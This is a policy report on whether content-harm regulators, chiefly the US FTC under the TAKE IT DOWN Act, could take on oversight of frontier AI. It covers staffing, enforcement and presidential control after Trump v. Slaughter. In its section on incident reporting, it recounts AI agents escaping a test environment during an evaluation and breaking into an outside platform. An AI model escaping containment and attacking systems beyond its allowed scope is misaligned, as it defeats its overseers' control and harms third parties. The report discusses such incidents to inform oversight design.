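# Content-harm regulators and the oversight of frontier AI

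## What content-harm regulators do and what frontier AI oversight would require

Content-harm regulators are public authorities with a legal duty, called a content-harm mandate, to reduce harm from what people see, share or generate online. The mandate typically covers child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images, real or AI-made, shared without the consent of the person shown. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the British communications regulator Ofcom, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and the European Commission all have such mandates. When people began to make abusive images with generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request), these mandates gave the four agencies some of their first duties over AI.

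Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise concerns on a different scale from harmful content. Someone might use one to build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or its developer might lose control of it. Frontier oversight is public supervision of these severe risks, and it extends to models that no customer has yet used. Few governments have an institution built for this. The content-harm agencies already have investigators, legal powers and contacts inside technology companies, and a transfer takes place when an agency uses any of these in frontier oversight. Governments have not settled how far such transfers can go. In Britain, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was still examining how existing institutions need to respond.

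### How a content-harm law works

A content-harm law has four parts: a harm listed in the statute, a duty on the services that carry it, a regulator that checks whether they comply, and a penalty for those that do not.

Suppose a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate with a nudification tool (software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image) and posts it on a social network. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains how Britain's Online Safety Act applies. The network is a "user-to-user" service, one on which people share material with each other, so it must assess and reduce the risk of harm to its users. The Act treats AI-generated content that users share in the same way as content made by people. If the network has neglected its duties, Ofcom can fine it. Search services have duties too, and pornography sites must use effective age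 checks to keep children out. Some laws are narrower. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, requires platforms to remove an intimate image soon after the person shown reports it.

A regulator can check whether a company has complied by sending an information notice, a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers. The regulator usually asks about the company's trust and safety work, which means setting content rules, detecting violations and handling reports and appeals. It seldom asks how the company trained a model.

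Content-harm laws reached AI first partly because they already existed. A statute that covers what people post, such as abusive images, needs little or no amendment to cover what they post with the help of AI. The politics also favoured these laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, described a legislative reflex to "protect the children" that follows every new technology, and counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states. Ambrose, who writes for a think tank wary of heavy regulation, thinks many of those bills would do little good, but the count shows how readily legislators act when the victim is a child. Legislators have no such agreed starting point for severe risks from frontier models. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, noted continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely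 they are and how best to mitigate them.

These laws apply to a service based on what it does, regardless of how powerful its underlying model is. According to Ofcom, a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases for its answers and cannot generate pornography. The developer of such a chatbot would have no duties under the Act, even if it ran on the most capable model in the world.

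### The tasks of frontier oversight

A few laws and proposals overlap enough to give a working list of what a frontier overseer would do, though no single statute lists everything. The most developed law is the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of these models. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

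The fullest proposal from inside the industry is by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported the details. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security matters. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process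 meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. The limit on self-improvement might be a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to improve later ones.

Amodei runs a company that these rules would bind, along with its competitors, so Amodei has a stake in what the outline proposes. But the outline's argument against relying on the companies does not depend on Amodei's motives. Even if most of them behave safely, one that does not can put the public at risk.

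An overseer working under rules like these would have five kinds of work.

**Reading developers' risk assessments.** A developer describes what its model could do if misused or out of control and what safeguards are in place, and someone independent then has to judge whether the reasoning holds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified outside evaluator to review them publicly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. This is the closest of the five tasks to content-harm work, because the Online Safety Act also relies on companies' risk assessments. But someone who can tell whether a platform has underestimated the spread of NCII may not be able to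 tell whether a developer has underestimated its model's capabilities in virology.

**Testing dangerous capabilities.** A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. It is most useful before release, while the developer can still hold the model back. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body. Companies would submit models to it up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the US. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a response to that plan, identified two obstacles. Companies now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and there is no settled science of frontier assessment that testers can use to judge what a result proves. A third obstacle is testing capacity. The Institute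 for Security and Technology (2026) examined a US framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. If CAISI did not finish by the framework's deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staffing and tools.

**Receiving incident reports.** In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and the European AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In Britain it was unclear who, if anyone, OpenAI had to notify. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the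 AI minister in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements covered such an incident and whether they were adequate. The case is hard for content-harm law because nobody had posted anything and the damage came from a test inside a company.

**Checking security.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has, for most purposes, stolen the model. Anthropic's policy paper would require developers to secure their whole development environment against insiders and outsiders, including well-resourced states, and to publish a high-level description of their security programme. An overseer has to check more than that description. It also has to protect itself. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that a body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models would become one of the world's most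 valuable targets for spies.

**Supervising models used only inside the company.** Developers use their newest models for their own research before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. Amodei's embedded evaluators and waiting period address this stage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also listed weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment as a separate gap. A content-harm regulator usually learns of a problem from a user, a victim or a journalist. A model used only inside the company has no outside users, so the overseer depends on its own inspectors, the company's reports and whistleblowers.

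This work is of limited use unless somebody can act on the results. The AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise to test models but lacks that authority. The committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the company and the public testers disagree about safety.

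### Three positions on the existing regulators

Several regulators hold that content mandates build a capacity that governments can extend. eSafety (2024) commented on Australian plans for mandatory AI guardrails in high-risk settings, supporting a coordinated approach in which expert regulators enforce the rules in the fields they know. Ofcom told a Commons inquiry into AI governance that early funding for its online safety duties had allowed it to build on its existing AI skills and technical expertise. *All industries should adopt safety by design for AI* (Hersey, 2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has since called for every industry that uses AI to consider the effect on consumers from the outset. These agencies are describing their own usefulness, and eSafety was discussing high-risk uses of AI rather than the supervision of a laboratory's unreleased model. Ofcom's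 evidence is more telling because it describes how funding for one duty paid for skills that another could use.

The opposing worry is that content work takes money and attention that frontier oversight needs. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, comes closest to stating it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described an AI Office with too few staff for its mandate and only a small unit for the riskiest models. Amendments then before the EU's legislators would also make the office responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated for its strictest platform rules. Christoph judged that the added duties would worsen the shortage. The argument concerns one office, not content regulation in general, but its reasoning applies more widely.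 An agency with a fixed budget and a queue of complaints from identifiable victims will find it hard to keep its best engineers on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. British regulators have already told MPs and peers, according to Computer Weekly, that a lack of capacity and resources held back their work on discrimination and other rights harms from AI more than a lack of powers did.

Christoph also gives evidence for the first position. The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could draw on years of experience with competition law, so expertise in one field did carry over to another.

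Others want a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single, independent AI regulator in Britain, and the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted one "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee found that laws written for particular harms and sectors leave gaps and mostly apply only once a system is in use, and that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block their release. In the United States, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion by analogy with nuclear power and environmental protection. Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) sketched a five-member commission that could investigate, demand periodic reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats, but left open whether it should also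 license developers.

Some supporters of a new institution do not want a government department. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, rejected a regulator under White House control and preferred independent standard-setting and auditing.

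The case for a separate body is strongest on powers, because anyone can check the gap in the law. The case against using the existing agencies at all is weaker, since a parliament can widen their statutory powers and a new commission would have to hire from the same small pool of experts. Sobel's regulator would also cover automated decisions and privacy, so frontier risk could have to compete for its attention, as Christoph feared would happen in Brussels.

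### The four assets

These disagreements depend largely on what an agency has built up through content work and how much of it would be useful in overseeing an AI laboratory. Four assets might transfer, and each agency's record can be judged by them.

Investigators who can analyze a recommendation algorithm have some of the background needed to evaluate a frontier model's capabilities, but perhaps not enough. Most people with the missing expertise work for AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations called talent the scarcest resource that a frontier AI regulator would need.

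A regulator's powers are its legal authority to demand information, inspect, give orders and impose penalties. The main question for frontier AI is whether that authority applies to a developer that has trained a model but not yet offered it to anyone.

Industry relationships are the working contacts, reporting channels and codes of practice that an agency shares with the companies it regulates. Many come from co-regulation, in which industry drafts rules that a public authority approves and can enforce. These relationships can speed up an inquiry, but they can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

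Public standing is the trust of citizens, legislators and foreign partners that allows a regulator to survive unpopular decisions. Content-harm agencies have an advantage over a new technical body because they deal with injuries people recognise. The Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the public would trust an overseer that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. But people who trust an agency to get a fake nude taken down do not necessarily trust it to halt a training run, and the agency may bring opponents it made while policing speech.

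## The US Federal Trade Commission and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law in the United States. Most of its work has nothing to do with harmful content. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, it has duties under more than 80 laws, on matters from mergers to telemarketing. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave it a content-harm mandate. The Act makes it a crime to publish NCII, and federal prosecutors handle those cases. It also requires platforms to remove NCII when the person shown asks them to, and the FTC enforces that duty. Both provisions cover AI-made fakes as well as real photographs. Platforms had a year to prepare, and enforcement of the removal duty began on 19 May 2026.

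### How the removal duty works

Section 3 of the Act places the duty on "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and meet one of two tests. A service qualifies if it primarily provides a forum for user-created material such as messages, videos, images or games, as a social network does. It also qualifies if it publishes or hosts NCII in the regular course of its business, as a "revenge porn" site does. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and sites such as online newspapers, where the operator selects most of the content and the comments are incidental.

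In guidance for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan suggest that the first test applies to each service separately. A company in another line of business could therefore have duties for a single app where people share pictures. On the same reading, an image generator with a large public gallery might be a covered platform. A chatbot that shows each image only to the person who asked for it probably would not be, because it provides no forum. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap.

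A victim, or someone authorised to act for them, can send the platform a written removal request. A valid request has a physical or electronic signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. Within 48 hours of receiving it, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, says it is unclear what counts as a reasonable effort. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable if the image later turns out to be lawful, so a cautious company has good reason to remove whatever people report.

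The Act treats a failure to comply as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which puts the FTC in a stronger position than usual. Gould (2026), the agency's acting inspector general, explained the usual difficulty in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges*. If a company has behaved deceptively but has broken no existing rule, the FTC must win an administrative proceeding and then go to a federal court before it can recover money for consumers. It must also quantify their losses. In a 2025 settlement with the operator of a pornography site that had failed to block abusive videos, the FTC obtained no money for the victims because it could not do this.

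Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation without proving that anyone lost money. A frontier AI regulator would also have difficulty proving financial loss, since a developer can create a serious risk with a model that no consumer has bought. Civil penalties would therefore suit frontier oversight better than refunds.

### A complaint from victim to agency

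Suppose the teenager in the earlier example posts the fake nude of a classmate on X. The classmate, or a parent, opens the post's menu, chooses the option to report content under the Act and completes a form. According to X's *US Take It Down Act*, people without an account can use a separate form in its help centre. The 48 hours begin when X receives a valid request. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC recommends that platforms give each request an identifying number, so that the victim, the platform and law enforcement know they are discussing the same image. It also recommends that platforms tell whoever made the request whether they removed the image and, if not, why.

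If the image is still online after 48 hours, the classmate can report it on the FTC's complaint site. According to an FTC video guide, the victim enters which platform is involved, where the image is and what happened when they tried to have it removed. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform, and the victim doesn't need to list duplicates. The victim decides how much personal information to give. The FTC also accepts complaints about a platform whose removal process is broken or impossible to find.

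The FTC cannot take the image down itself. It can investigate and sue the platform, while the police and the FBI deal with the person who posted the image. A complaint to the FTC is therefore mainly evidence of how a platform behaves, and several complaints about the same company may reveal a pattern. The agency has long worked this way on fraud, where consumer reports prompt many of its investigations.

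The FTC was less familiar with the material it would have to handle. CyberScoop's *FTC wants a new, segregated software system to police deepfake porn* (2025) reported that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked Congress in May 2025 for resources including an isolated computer system, because investigators would probably have to store child sexual abuse material. Ferguson also wanted specialised prosecutors and investigators, and warned of the psychological toll of reviewing such images. The FTC later put the cost of the reporting system, victim-centred procedures and trained staff at about $10 million, according to Gould.

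### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies to remind them of their obligations, and the FTC opened the complaint site on 19 May. The recipients included Meta, TikTok, X, the dating companies Match Group and Bumble, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Alphabet (FTC, 2026). Several of these companies also develop AI models, but the letters concerned the services on which their users share material. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models, were not on the list. The FTC's contacts from this work are therefore likely to be with trust and safety teams, and they do not include some of the most important frontier developers.

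On 20 May the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. These letters came closest to the source of the images, but the alleged violation was narrow. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote in the warning that the sites appeared to have no process through which victims could request removal (FTC, 2026). He gave each company 48 hours to contact the agency about its plans to comply, and added that the letter was not a formal finding. Section 3 does not ban the tool itself, so a site could in principle add a removal form, honour every request and keep selling the software, although it might still break other laws.

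The letters also help clarify when the FTC can act. Asked in March about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency would have to wait for complaints, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026). That is true for the removal of a particular image, because a platform has no duty to remove it until a victim asks. But a covered platform must offer a removal process whether or not anyone has complained, and FTC staff can check for one by looking at the site, as they did in the nudification cases.

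The FTC does not appear to have brought or settled a lawsuit under section 3 by early December 2026. A law firm's selection of federal enforcement actions in August, the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), included FTC cases over car dealership fees, bill payments and credit repair, but none under the Act. It also included a children's privacy case against TikTok, which the Justice Department settled for up to $400 million after a referral from the FTC. In late September the agency was still encouraging victims to come forward in its guide *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Its October suit over a service for victims of sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, was a conventional deception case. The FTC (2026) accused the operator of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

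Six months is a short time to build a federal case, and the FTC does not usually announce its investigations. Some platforms may also have improved their procedures after the letters, a success that would not appear in court records. So far, the agency has shown that it can set up a complaint system and issue warnings on time, but not that it can prove a violation against a company that contests the case. Some offenders may never appear in court, since Ferguson told Congress that much of the material comes from people abroad who are unlikely to respond to civil enforcement. That would be a smaller obstacle in frontier oversight, because many of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States.

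### What the work teaches FTC staff

The first skill is complaint intake. Staff must design a form that distressed people can complete, protect what they send and pick out the reports that justify an investigation. An agency that received incident reports from AI developers would need some of the same skills, especially in separating sensitive files from ordinary ones. But while a victim can show that an image is still online, a developer's account of an agent that escaped its test environment might run to thousands of pages of logs that the agency would need engineers to interpret.

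Staff also learn to check a company's procedures, including whether a removal form exists, whether someone without an account can use it and how long the company takes to respond. This is useful practice for any regulator that supervises companies through their internal processes. A body overseeing frontier AI, for example, would check whether a developer had a working channel for employees to report safety problems. It would also have to judge whether the developer's technical safeguards worked, which it could not determine by checking procedures.

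The most technical part of the work is image matching. Hashing software turns a picture into a short string of characters, often called a digital fingerprint. A platform can compare this with the fingerprints of new uploads. The FTC directs adult victims to StopNCII.org, a free service that creates the fingerprint and sends it to participating platforms without sending the image. Ordinary hashes match only identical files, so a small edit defeats them. Orrick advised companies to also consider perceptual hashing, which can detect altered copies. The platforms do the matching, but FTC staff need to understand its limits to decide whether a company made a reasonable effort.

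Some outside observers doubt that the agency is ready even for this. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, approved of the emphasis on simple reporting options. But Branum pointed out that the FTC had in effect begun to regulate content moderation, which is hard and which the agency is "not used to doing". Branum thought the scale of the task would require staff and technology comparable to a major social media company's. The FTC does lack experience, but it may need fewer resources than that because it only has to investigate failures, not process every request.

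None of this work requires the FTC to examine the model that made an image, or even to know which model it was, what data its developer used to train it, or why its safeguards failed to stop the user. The platform's duty is the same whether the image came from a frontier model or from free software on a home computer. This makes the law easier to enforce, because the agency does not have to trace an image to its origin. However, the FTC could enforce the law successfully for a decade without gaining any experience of capability evaluations.

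### AI cases outside the Act

The FTC has come closer to overseeing the models themselves through its older authority over unfair and deceptive practices. It has brought several cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece otherwise critical of the agency, describes two of them. DoNotPay promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested the claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53 percent, and ordered the company to stop making claims it could not support.

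The Workado case involved a basic form of model evaluation, in which somebody had to measure what the product could do so that the FTC could compare the result with the company's advertising. A capability evaluation for frontier oversight has to work without such a benchmark, because a developer is unlikely to advertise that its model can help someone make a weapon. Deception law is therefore of little use to the FTC when a developer makes no claim about a danger. It would be more useful against a developer that published a safety policy and then ignored it.

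In a few privacy cases the FTC has required companies to delete AI models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement it had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures, as well as the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. The FTC imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in 2022, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in 2023. The FTC justified each order by how the company had obtained or used people's data, so the same grounds would not apply to a developer that trained a dangerous model on lawful data.

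The FTC has also retreated from a legal theory that could have extended its reach. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews, and a consent order barred the company from offering a tool for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, arguing that the tool also had legitimate uses. In December 2025, under Ferguson's leadership, the FTC reopened the order and set it aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision followed from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

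There are fair arguments for that decision. Almost any general-purpose tool can help someone deceive, and the FTC had little evidence that particular people had posted fake reviews written with Rytr. But frontier oversight depends on intervening because of what a model makes possible, before anyone has misused it. The Rytr reversal suggests the current FTC would be reluctant to use its general authority in this way without new legislation.

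The FTC has been more willing to question how developers shape their models' answers. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a developer would probably be deceiving users if, without telling them, it steered a model towards goals they did not expect at the expense of accuracy. Keith Fentonmiller objected in Techdirt that the FTC had identified no deceived consumer and that such choices are protected speech. Enforcing the policy would require staff who understand how training and instructions affect a model's output. That knowledge would be useful in frontier oversight, although the FTC would be applying it to a different problem.

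The September 2025 study of companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate a friend or confidant, has more in common with frontier oversight. The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing a chatbot. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC can order such industry studies without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all develop frontier models, so the FTC was asking about pre-release testing at companies that a frontier regulator would also supervise.

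The study gives the FTC information but no control over the products. It can end in a public report, and the findings may lead to separate enforcement cases, but neither happens quickly. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video streaming companies to provide data for a similar study, and it published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the models the companies described would be long out of date by the time the findings were published.

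### Staff, money and technologists

The FTC was short of technical staff before it began working on AI. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*, written before the agency had a separate technology office, counted only nine technologists and reported that the most senior one had left within months of joining. In February 2023 the FTC created an Office of Technology to bring engineers, data scientists and other specialists into its investigations and policy work. The office still appeared in the agency's April 2026 budget request, but the request's summary divides staff only between consumer protection and competition, so it doesn't show whether the office has grown.

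The FTC's staff has shrunk. By May 2025 the agency had already cut nearly 100 people, leaving 1,221, according to MLex's *US FTC chair says staff will be at lowest level*. About 250 employees left during the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, and Gould noted that this was nearly double the usual number. More than 100 of them left through a deferred resignation programme, according to Weingarten's *At what cost?* (2026). Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 full-time positions for 2026 (Epstein Becker Green, 2026). In its 2027 request, the FTC asked to regain most of what it had lost.

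| Fiscal year | Funding | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2019 | $291–310 million | 1,100–1,160 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,183 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 |
| 2027 (requested) | $426.7 million | 1,183 |

The FTC now has about as many staff as it did in the 2010s, before it had to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act or deal with generative AI. Ferguson has defended the reductions, telling Congress that the agency could not sustain the previous administration's hiring surge. He may be right about the budget, but the reductions leave fewer people to carry out more duties. President Trump's removal of two Democratic commissioners in 2025 raises a separate problem of independence.

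Gould reported in February 2026 that the FTC was trying to hire 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians, with an emphasis on paralegals as a cheaper way to support litigation. The statisticians could matter in an agency that once had nine technologists, but nothing suggests that the FTC is hiring them to test AI models. According to MLex (2026), the budget request would keep spending on privacy and identity protection, the area of consumer protection that includes the model-deletion cases, almost flat in 2027 at $17.8 million and 71 staff.

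The FTC won a $14.6 million federal grant to develop a data analysis system, and Ferguson planned to extend a pilot programme that brought more technology in-house. Both address a problem Ferguson described to Congress in 2025: the agency receives enormous quantities of data in its cases and often has to pay contractors to store and search it. Better systems would help investigators handle a developer's internal records, but would not help them much in deciding whether a model could assist in a cyberattack.

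Security is another weak point for the FTC, which might one day hold secrets about unreleased models. Gould listed protecting the agency's information systems among its four most serious management challenges and put safeguarding nonpublic information on a watch list. The agency's chief information officer has also left, according to GovCIO's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years*. Inspectors general routinely raise such concerns, so this doesn't mean that the FTC's systems are unusually poor. But the Council on Foreign Relations' warning about spies would apply especially to the FTC, because its systems were not designed with frontier models in mind.

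On this evidence, the FTC's AI expertise has probably stayed flat or shrunk. A reliable count of the Office of Technology's staff could change that judgment, since a small team can grow while the agency shrinks, but the budget makes such growth difficult. Congress required the FTC to spend at least $10 million of its 2026 funds on the TAKE IT DOWN Act while cutting the total by about $42 million. The money left for everything else fell by at least $52 million, or about 12 percent. This supports the worry that content work can crowd out other tasks, even if the Act accounts for only a fifth of the fall. It also shows that Congress will reserve money for a specific duty in a year of cuts, and it could do the same for frontier AI oversight if it gave the FTC that job.

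## The FTC's independence after the 2025 removals

Congress could give the FTC money and staff for frontier oversight, but the president would now have the final say over how the agency used them. For ninety years, FTC commissioners could make decisions the president disliked without losing their jobs. The Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026, in a case that began when President Trump dismissed two commissioners.

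### The original design

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and put five commissioners in charge. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and each serves for seven years. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the president chooses one commissioner as chair, according to the FTC. By statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit lawyers call for-cause protection. Policy disagreements did not qualify, so a new president usually had to work with some commissioners chosen by a predecessor.

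The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey without giving a cause that the statute recognised. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to control the people who carry them out. The justices distinguished the FTC from the post office by describing the commission's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning that it decided cases somewhat like a court and helped Congress with rules and reports. On that view it exercised no executive power, so Congress could protect its members. Congress later gave dozens of other agencies similar protection.

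### From the removals to *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, and in March Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, so only Slaughter's claim went forward.

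Slaughter won in the lower courts. A federal district judge held that *Humphrey's Executor* decided the case and barred officials from interfering with Slaughter's work. In September 2025 a divided appeals court refused to suspend that order, reasoning that the government could not win while a precedent about the same agency and clause still stood. The Supreme Court then suspended the order. It gave no explanation, and three justices dissented, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*. It also agreed to hear the case before the appeals court made a final ruling.

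On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president. Officials who help to carry out the laws use that power, he reasoned, so the president must be able to dismiss them. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first government departments and accepted that the president could remove their heads. The modern FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. The majority considered all of this executive work, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

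In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution has no provision on removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". Sotomayor and her fellow dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

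The ruling limits the options for frontier AI oversight beyond the FTC. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A new commission that inspected AI developers, fined them or blocked a training run would fit that description, so Cass Sunstein's proposed five-member AI commission would probably be no more independent than the FTC. An agency that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to independence, since the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. However, it could not compel developers to act on its findings.

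### The commission in December 2026

Only two of the five seats are filled, both by Republicans: Ferguson, the chair, and Mark Meador, who joined in April 2025. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left to become US attorney for Utah. Trump's first choice to replace her, the car mat manufacturer David MacNeil, withdrew in November after months without a confirmation vote, according to *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC* (Dayen, 2026). Trump then nominated Christopher Mufarrige, the consumer protection chief who signed the nudification warnings. Mufarrige had a Senate hearing on 1 December, as the administration hurried to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

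Two commissioners are enough to run the agency. The law firm Steptoe's *And Then There Were Two* explains that a vacancy does not reduce the remaining members' powers, and that the president need not nominate anyone to fill it. The limit of three seats per party still applies, but a president can comply with it by leaving two seats empty, so it does not guarantee the other party any representation.

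Until 2025, commissioners from the minority party could see how the FTC reached its decisions and publish their objections, as Ferguson did in the Rytr case. The present commission has no minority-party members who could do the same.

### White House direction of AI policy

Trump had begun to direct the independent agencies long before the Court approved. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required them to submit significant regulations to the White House for review and to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the agency's existing orders on the same ground. The FTC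 reversed its Rytr order five months later.

In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides, or preempts, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order told the FTC to consult David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The FTC responded with the proposed policy statement on steering models away from accuracy. It appeared on 1 July 2026, more than three months after the deadline and two days after the *Slaughter* ruling.

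The two commissioners approved the notice unanimously. Ferguson said public comments would help the commission write a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI, according to the FTC. The FTC criticised Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act in the announcement, as the president had in his order. The state's legislature had already repealed the disputed provision on discrimination, Stateline reported. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy by early December.

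It is hard to tell how much the FTC was following White House orders and how much it agreed with them. Ferguson had opposed the Rytr order before Trump returned to office, so he would probably have reversed it without being told to. The statement on state laws is better evidence that the FTC was following orders, because the White House chose the subject and framed the legal question. The missed deadline suggests that the FTC kept some control over the timing.

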